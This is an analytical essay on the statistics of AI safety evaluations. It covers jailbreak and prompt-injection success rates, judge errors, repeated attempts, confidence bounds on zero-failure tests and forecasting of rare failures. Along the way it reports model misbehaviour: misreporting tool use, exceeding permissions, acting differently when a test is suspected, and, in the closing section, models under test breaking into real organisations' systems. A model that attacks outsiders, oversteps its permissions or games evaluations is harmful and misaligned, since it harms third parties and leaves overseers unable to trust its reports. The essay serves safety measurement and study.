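A list of "harmful" requests may also contain many that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies prohibit. Without any jailbreak, the models Chu and colleagues tested "failed" on between 31 and 52 per cent of the requests, and on 80 to 94 per cent in some categories. But one of the requests asks how subscriptions on adult websites work, and answering it would not violate the companies' policies on any reasonable reading. Of the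 ten requests on political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Yet Chu and colleagues had presented a success rate above 80 per cent in that category as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

Careful tests can have a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers. With 15 attempts, attackers had a 20.0 per cent chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra card gives a figure of 27.0 per cent for Sol, with the same number of attempts on a benchmark from the same company. The July test used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while the September test used 1,810 and included attacks from April, so Sol's rate could have risen by a third without Sol becoming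 any weaker.

Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in the July test and Astra's 8.5 per cent in the September test therefore do not show that Opus 5 is four times as robust. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include some, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Opus 5 may well be more robust, since its lead is much larger than the shift in Sol's score, but these cards are not enough to determine by how much.

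### How the judge changes the number

Once the model has responded, a judge has to decide whether the attack worked. Let a be the true probability of success. The judge correctly flags a share of the real successes, called the true positive rate or TPR, and wrongly flags a share of the failures, called the false positive rate or FPR. The rate that testers should expect to see is then

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

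Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that are equally vulnerable (a = 0.5). The judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. As a result, A's expected rate is 0.46 and B's is 0.60, so B looks 14 points worse entirely because of the judge's errors. To produce these rates, the judge must catch 76 per cent of the successes on A and wrongly flag 16 per cent of the failures (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46). On B it must catch 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flag 30 per cent of the failures (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60).

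Something like this happens with real models. Two different judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful help, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, the judge flagged empty responses that contained only a technical marker, until the researchers filtered them out. AI judges can also favour text from their own model. The paper recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method, which testers rarely do.

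If testers know both error rates, they can solve the formula for a to get a corrected estimate, (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For system B this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.5, the true value. The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, which someone has to measure against a standard that experts agree on.

False positives matter most when the true rate is very low, as it is in many system cards. Suppose attacks succeed 0.2 per cent of the time, and the judge catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of failures. The expected measured rate is then about 1.2 per cent, six times too high, and about 85 per cent of the flagged cases are false alarms. Reviewers can remove these by checking the flagged cases by hand, as OpenAI did in the tests for its always-on agents, where two of the flagged attempts were false alarms. But they don't recheck the cases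 the judge didn't flag, so the successes it missed stay uncounted. If the reviewers are right, the expected rate becomes TPR × a, which is too low if the judge misses any successes.

Some success criteria leave much less room for error than others. In the browser tests in the Opus 5 card, a program inside the test environment checks whether the hidden instruction took effect. For jailbreaks, the judge often has to decide whether a response would meaningfully help someone do harm, and experts can disagree about that. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists judge errors, the choice of prompts and variation in a model's answers to the same prompt among the reasons for "substantial uncertainty" in its safety grades.

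### One attempt or many

Because models vary their answers, an attacker who fails can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 14 per cent chance of working at least once in 15 attempts. In 392 attempts, the chance is 98 per cent.

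Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with an established one on the model Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, respectively. For the established method, they took one response to each request, so 0.31 is roughly the chance that a single response is harmful. For their own, they collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and checked whether it had succeeded, so 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival with three-year survival.

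They then reran part of the experiment. The new method varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Under nearly all of these settings, a single response succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from trying many times and counting only the best result. They also put plain requests, without any jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the study by Chu and colleagues scored 88 per cent against the same model, and most of the others scored below 60. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks do little more than repetition would.

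Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable when an attacker can keep retrying, because a one-attempt rate would make the model look safer than it is against that attacker. The problem is only in comparing rates with different numbers of attempts, and even that is sometimes acceptable. Anthropic points out that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, which is more than the 2.0 per cent that attackers achieved against Opus 5 in 15 attempts. The extra attempts could only raise the rate for Opus 5, so the comparison still supports the conclusion that it did better on this benchmark.

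Testers can avoid this difficulty by printing the number of attempts beside the rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, labels each figure in its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as the "chance of a break within one attempt". GPT-6.2 Astra's figure for chemical misuse is 1.4 per cent. By the formula, that could mean a chance of up to about 19 per cent of at least one break in 15 independent attempts, and possibly more if the attacker learns from each failure.

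### Why 15 attempts are not 15 times as dangerous

The formula can also show how evenly a model's weaknesses are spread. In the prompt injection test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0 per cent, of the time. The reported figure is 2.0 per cent. Rounding can't account for the difference, because even a one-attempt rate of 0.15 per cent, the lowest that rounds to 0.2, would give 2.2 per cent.

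The same thing happens in a test of AI agents by Arena, a company that ranks models. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 models whose weights anyone can download. On average, the models complied in 15 per cent of runs, but over five runs they complied at least once with 28.8 per cent of the requests. The table compares some of the reported figures with what the formula predicts when the odds are equal.

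| Model and test | Attempts | Rate at one attempt | Expected with equal odds | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, prompt injection | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt injection | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt injection | 15 | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, dangerous requests | 5 | 44.2% | 94.6% | 68.3% |

In every row the reported figure is lower than the formula predicts, which means that some scenarios or requests are much easier for attackers than others. Extra attempts help most where each attempt has a small but nonzero chance of success. They add nothing where attacks never succeed, and little where the first attempt usually succeeds. Repeated attempts therefore produce fewer new successes when the success rate varies across scenarios or requests than when it is uniform with the same average.

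A small average attack success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose that 5.4 per cent of attempts succeed in one of the prompt injection benchmark's 28 scenarios and none succeed in the other 27. The average is then 0.2 per cent at one attempt and 2.0 per cent at 15, the same as the figures reported for Opus 5. But somebody whose agent works in that one scenario faces a 57 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed, and everybody else faces none. Many other patterns would also fit the two reported figures.

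Other tests in the Opus 5 card show directly how unevenly successful attacks are spread across scenarios. Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model controls a computer through its screen. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts, 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded. That is about 15 of 2,800, all in one scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. In a similar test with 40 coding scenarios, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, where equal odds would have given about 27.

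Both rates are correct, so a developer could honestly report either that attacks succeed 0.56 per cent of the time or that a persistent attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios, though the first sounds much better. The lower figure applies to a single malicious web page that an agent happens to read, and the higher one to an attacker who keeps trying against the same target. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually know less about their target than this one did, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

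### The same model in different settings

The card shows how much Opus 5's attack success rate depends on what the model is doing, though people often speak of the rate as a fixed property of the model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against four Claude models, all with extended thinking on. Only the last row includes Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Setting | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
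|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 7.03% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 7.14% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Browser use | 3.70% | 31.5% | 0.93% | 29.7% |
| Browser use with strongest safeguards | 0% | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |

The attackers and the number of attempts differed between settings, so the change in a model's rate from one row to the next isn't due to the setting alone. All four models faced the same test within each row, but their order changes from row to row, so which one best resists prompt injection depends on the test. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding and eight times worse in the browser. Sonnet 5 did best in coding and in the browser, but came third in computer use.

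Extended thinking doesn't have a consistent effect either. In coding, turning it on reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent, but in the browser it raised the success rate from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent. A developer who turned it on for browsing because of the coding result would have made the product less robust.

The last row shows how much the surrounding product can affect attack success. Without safeguards, at least one attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios. With the strongest safeguards, which check both incoming material and the model's actions, no attack succeeded in any scenario. Anthropic says the product never runs entirely without safeguards, so the rates in the row above describe a version no customer uses.

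The rates also depend on the length of the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful requests about elections that were sent as single messages. When simulated users worked up to a harmful request over several turns, the model responded appropriately in 91 per cent of 120 conversations.

A model can also respond differently depending on whether a person uses it through a website or an API, the interface for programmers through which most benchmarks run. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the ChatGPT website and the API. They asked each question three times, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses. The model often answered a question through one route but refused it through the other, and in some conditions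 up to 21 per cent of the questions got inconsistent answers when the researchers repeated them. The questions included no attacks, so the study doesn't show how much a jailbreak rate would change between the two routes. But it gives a good reason not to assume that a rate from the API holds for the website, which has its own system prompt and moderation.

A failure rate therefore describes a specific configuration, including the model's version, thinking mode, instructions, tools and safeguards. It carries over to a new setting much less well than the bench-tested reliability of Leveson's valve, because ordinary product changes can change the rate severalfold.

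### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Even if the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the setting are all well chosen, researchers still have to decide what should count as success. In most jailbreak research, a model counts as safe if it refuses, although Chouldechova and colleagues note that other researchers increasingly question this.

A prominent recent example is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, then averages the two, with more weight on refusals.

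The company gives sensible reasons for this design. The index rewards useful answers as well as refusals, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, in areas with no legitimate use, and industry partners helped to choose them. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Refusal is a good criterion within these limits, because declining a request that has no legitimate purpose in any version harms nobody, and a judge can recognise a refusal much more easily than assess how dangerous an answer is.

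Artificial Analysis also chose its test settings to match how a motivated attacker could use each model. It tests commercial models through their makers' own services and runs downloadable models itself, without safety classifiers. This makes downloadable models look worse, but Artificial Analysis states the conditions clearly, and many published rates come without such a statement.

People misread the score when they treat it as a measure of safety in general. Artificial Analysis introduces the index by citing recent incidents in which models pursued the goals they had been given with harmful side effects. A test of whether models refuse harmful requests can't measure that behavior, because the request in such cases may be harmless. The company describes the index as a starting point and lists malicious use of tools for a later version. In Leveson's terms, the index tests whether one control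 works, but the incidents involve a hazard that this control doesn't address.

Combining refusals and answers in one score also hides information. Suppose refusals of harmful requests counted twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refused 99 per cent of harmful requests and answered 90 per cent of harmless ones would score 96. A model that refused 95 per cent and answered 98 per cent would also score 96, although it would let through five times as many harmful requests. A company choosing a model to summarise medical papers might prefer the second, and a company offering a chatbot to anonymous users might prefer the first, so both would need to see the two rates separately.

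Anthropic does report refusals of malicious requests and completion of permitted ones separately for its coding agent. Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.37 per cent against 89.00 per cent), but it completed fewer of the sensitive but permitted tasks, such as testing a website for security holes (91.55 per cent against 99.82 per cent). At least part of Sonnet 5's advantage on malicious requests may come from being more reluctant in general, rather than from being better at telling the two kinds of request apart. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Luna's higher scores against jailbreaks may likewise partly reflect "a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones". Refusing a legitimate request can itself do harm, for example by delaying someone who is trying to fix a security hole.

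Testers don't agree on what counts as a refusal. SecureBio's test counts a polite answer as a refusal if a panel of AI models classifies it as having no substance. OpenAI's safe completion rate also gives credit for safe partial help, which a strict count of refusals would treat as a failure. These choices are all defensible, but switching from one to another could change a model's ranking even if its behaviour stayed the same.

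Developers sometimes accept a worse score from a less capable model, whose failures are less useful to an attacker. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a request, the conversation can switch from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. This combination scores slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of alignment, but Anthropic believes it is safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

With agents, the timing of a refusal also matters. Arena found that models that began by using a tool complied with 26.9 per cent of the dangerous requests, compared with 2.1 per cent for those that began by replying in words. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5 per cent of cases, a model took some action before eventually refusing. That first action may have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, and Arena's models were working in a sandbox with no internet connection. But if an agent sends an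 email and then refuses, the email has still been sent, and a judge who reads only the model's last message will record a refusal.

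## How much can a low or zero failure rate prove?

Several of the tests described so far ended without a failure. Astra never attacked the off-limits service in OpenAI's honeypot test, and no hidden instruction got past the strongest safeguards on Anthropic's browser agent. The true failure rate may still be above zero in such cases, because a test of 500 attempts will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000. But a result of zero does rule out high failure rates, and a short formula gives the highest rate still compatible with it.

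### The bound behind a zero

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p and that the trials are independent, so the result of one carries no information about the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

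p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of more than about 30 trials produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials. At that confidence level, 300 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a test of that size can't show that.

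A single failure makes less difference than people tend to assume. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.0 per cent after 300 trials with no failures, and about 1.6 per cent if one trial fails. Two developers reporting these results would have shown nearly the same thing about the safety of their systems.

### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each risky command. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the company's decision to switch most individual and team customers to auto mode in August.

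For one evaluation, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its agent with prompt injections. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them hidden from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times on each model. Outside the test, a successful attack would have led to something like stolen data or financial fraud. In auto mode, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each had no successful attacks in 720 attempts.

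The formula gives an upper bound of about 0.4 per cent if all 720 runs count as independent trials, and about 4 per cent if only the 72 scenarios do. For those same 72 scenarios, the 0.4 per cent bound is correct, because each run is a separate chance for the attack to succeed. For new scenarios of the same kind, the cautious bound is 4 per cent, because ten good runs on one scenario may be weak evidence of how the agent will handle another. This is a realistic concern, since all the successful attacks in Anthropic's earlier test of Opus 5 on computer use came from one scenario out of 14. For any single scenario, ten runs without a successful attack rule out only success rates above 26 per cent.

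The test could also show little about whether auto mode itself helps. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. At that rate, all 720 attempts on a model would fail about half the time even without auto mode. The comparison with OpenAI's coding agent is more informative, since 5.83 per cent of the same attacks (42 of 720) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode.

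On 26 August, less than two weeks after the switch, an outside researcher, Rehberger, reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of runs, according to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Rehberger did not present this as a general success rate, and three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. Even 15 per cent is far above either bound, but this doesn't contradict the bounds, because they apply to attacks like those in the test set and Rehberger was free to look for a different one.

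OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents, produced several zeros that need the same treatment.

| Test of dots | Trials without a failure | Bound if every trial is independent | Bound if only the groups are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails sent in bulk | 16,600 emails in 100 runs | 0.02% | 3.0% |
| Single emails refined by an attacker | 2,638 attempts in 100 chains | 0.11% | 3.0% |
| Misleading hints | 151 tasks | 2.0% | no groups reported |
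| Permission explicitly changed during a task | 17 tasks | 16% | no groups reported |

OpenAI reports the rate in the third test as 0.00 per cent, but zero failures in 151 tasks can't rule out a true rate of one in 60. The two decimal places wrongly suggest that the test could have detected a rate of one in 10,000.

### From a rate to a number of events

Whether a rate is low enough depends partly on how often people use the system, since the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of uses. In the simulated coding work described earlier, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or 0.063 per cent. Allowing for chance, the range is about 0.04 to 0.09 per cent. If the 0.063 per cent rate held elsewhere, a small team that gave the agent 50 tasks a day would get about one serious flag a month, and a service handling a million tasks a day would get more than 600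 a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries that represent real use perfectly and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 0.3 per cent, so the result is compatible with anything from zero to three million failures per billion queries.

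The harm from each failure matters as much as the count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking" (using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search) in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. It violated the rules on emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000. The rates are nearly the same, but most people would worry much more about the emotional reliance violations.

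Anthropic's page on auto mode uses a severity scale that runs from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for something like leaking a company's entire source code. Hardly anyone would notice if an agent overwrote a scratch file once in 10,000 sessions, but if it leaked the source code at that rate, a company with 10,000 sessions a week could expect about one leak a week.

By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 3V failure-free trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that a deployment of V uses will have at most one failure on average. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, and the developer wants the expected number to be at most 0.01, the tester needs about 300V failure-free trials.

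### A billion hours

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes, as an example, the aviation requirement that the worst failures be "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". Engineers usually translate this into a rate of about one failure in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about three times as long without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous operation. Running 1,000 copies side by side would cut that to about 342 years.

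In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method makes it practical to verify the very low failure rates such software requires. They concluded that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from failures found and fixed during development, still need far too much testing. They also examined fault-tolerant designs, in which separate teams write versions of the same program so that one can still work if another fails. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would very rarely fail together. But independence is an assumption that experiments can't confirm at such low rates either.

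Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They thought that software may meet such a target without anyone being able to demonstrate it, and that demonstrating it was more often the obstacle than building the software. Littlewood later described the reliability levels that people can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

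Statistical testing is still useful. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating the most critical software, though the standard also states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. If one failure in 1,000 uses is tolerable, 3,000 trials without a failure are enough, provided that the trials resemble real use.

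Aircraft nonetheless have a very good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its software met the safety requirements. The industry verifies software through code reviews, static analysis (checking a program without running it) and testing, all of which are slow and expensive. These methods work largely because engineers understand what the program will do in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is seldom possible for behaviour that a system has learned from data. So AI developers have to rely more on trials than aircraft makers do.

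AI evaluations can include far more trials than aircraft tests can. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, whereas nobody could fly an aircraft 1.3 million times before certifying it. A million trials without a failure would put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. That is low enough for many ordinary failures, but still far too high for a catastrophic failure in a service that handles billions of queries a day.

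Larger tests narrow the bound only for the conditions in the test. Three problems remain however many trials a developer runs.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that attacks arrive at random from a fixed population, but real attackers search for an attack that works and then reuse it. Suppose one in 10,000 possible attacks reliably defeats a product. A tester who tries 720 at random will find nothing 93 per cent of the time. An attacker who tries 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it and succeed almost every time. The tester's bound is correct for random attacks but nearly irrelevant to the risk from an attacker who searches this way.

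Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the reported comparison. Anthropic presents this as a sign of fairness, because the attacks were new to every model compared. But it also means that the attacks were not developed by searching for weaknesses in auto mode.

Apollo Research did conduct such a search, planting attacks in real coding sessions over two weeks to find where the classifier failed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic rightly warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo built the attacks to be difficult. The zero from Trajectory Labs, by contrast, may understate the real failure rate.

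Defences also change, which limits how long a developer can keep adding up trials without a failure. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it also missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. A clean record for the earlier version would therefore not have fully applied to the new one.

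### Use that differs from the test

Even without attackers, people may use a model in ways that the test set doesn't represent. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next, so a rate that is accurate in March may be wrong in June for the same model. The comparison is rough, because part of the variation came from changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models and from other adjustments.

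Their data also show that a zero failure rate can be uninformative. In OpenAI's test of challenging prompts about extremism, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had an unsafe rate of 0.0 per cent. In real conversations, however, the rate of disallowed extremist content per 100,000 responses was 0.1 for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. All of these rates are low, and the smallest rests on very few cases. But a developer who relied on the test would have seen no change, even though the real rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

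Failure rates can also change as tasks get longer. OpenAI gave its dots a series of tasks with different permissions and checked whether they stayed within the limits of each one. It flagged moderate violations in 8.6 per cent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent when there were ten. More runs of the shorter version would have made the 8.6 per cent estimate more precise, but customers who leave a dot running for weeks would still have learned little about how often it would exceed its permissions.

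### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. In its simulation of coding work, OpenAI looked for signs of such suspicion in the models' written reasoning. It found them in 8.83 per cent of the simulated tasks for Astra and 2.56 per cent of the same tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.75 per cent in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so the gap between it and Astra's result may partly reflect Astra's own tendency to show such signs, as well as flaws in the simulation.

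OpenAI checked whether recognising tests could explain Astra's better results. It excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reasonably good evidence for the comparison between the two models, but weaker evidence for Astra's absolute rate, because a model can recognise a test without writing so, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

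Ordinary tests are much easier to recognise than this simulation. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of those from real conversations. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The result shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise the tests when asked, but not that it had been thinking about them while it worked.

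A model that recognises a test could fail more or less often than it would in real use. It might behave better in order to pass, or it might take risks it would otherwise avoid because it treats the setting as unreal. The UK AI Security Institute could not rule out the second explanation for Astra's simulated attacks on outside projects. Running more trials doesn't solve either problem, because a model that can recognise one trial can probably recognise the next 10,000 too.

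### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

The best reply to these doubts is that researchers can estimate failure rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. Several groups developed ways to do this in 2025 and 2026, and some checked their estimates against what happened later or in a much larger sample.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, work with the probability that a given query produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only that the query failed to produce harm, while their method uses how close it came:

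1. Take a test set of, say, 1,000 queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Convert each p into the score −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in 100,000, which gives a forecast for the worst query in a deployment of that size.

For example, suppose that the top 1 per cent of queries start at an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent, and the top 0.1 per cent start at 1 per cent. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. The straight line implies that it will shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A developer that has tested only 1,000 queries would therefore forecast that the worst query has an elicitation probability of about 5 per cent among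 10,000 queries and 13 per cent among 100,000.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on older Claude models, using 100,000 automatically written queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities and would have mattered little in practice. The method underestimated the probability, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

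The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases. All of this assumes that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may find new uses, and they leave both problems for later work.

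In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the elicitation probability of a single query with fewer samples than direct sampling needs. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in five and the original one time in 10,000, each harmful answer counts as 1/2,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would give about 100 harmful answers, so the estimate would be (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, which is the correct one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answers about 95 per cent of the time.

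*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a second model. It samples from the original model, pauses at intervals, and shifts sampling towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event, using weights to correct for the extra sampling. Both methods need a query to start from and a judge that rarely mislabels safe answers as failures, since false alarms can easily outnumber real failures when failures are this rare.

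Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, worked on the choice of queries instead. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model redo a response, as in the simulation of Astra's coding work. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the two sets of conversations.

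In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's conventional tests with challenging prompts predicted 7. Most of the simulation's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The simulation also largely avoided the problem of models recognising a test, at least with GPT-5.2, which showed signs of doing so at rates within 2.6 times those in real conversations.

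The method did less well against the simple forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. The researchers say this is largely because the rates in many categories hardly moved and the simulation has a fixed bias that mainly affects those categories. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the method came closer in eight. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They disclosed that they had improved the simulation after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and that they later corrected two mistakes that had made the method look better than it was.

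Their largest error was on calculator hacking by GPT-5.4, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. They think they have since fixed the main cause, but a developer who needed the forecast for a more serious behaviour would have had to decide whether to release the model without knowing about the fault.

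Failures that nobody has thought of are even harder to bound. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 real responses, they could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000. The formula for zero observed failures would have given a limit of one in 230,000, but it applies only to failures that testers already know how to recognise. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

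## How can harm occur when measured failure rates are low?

Even if every failure rate in a developer's system card is accurate, its models could still do serious harm. Between January and July 2026, models under test at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. The testers had switched off or reduced the safeguards used in public products, so the refusal rates published for those products didn't apply. But the incidents are unusually well documented, and they show several ways harm can occur even when measured failure rates are low.

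### Correct work in the wrong setting

Companies often measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cyber test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about 0.004 per cent, a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations.

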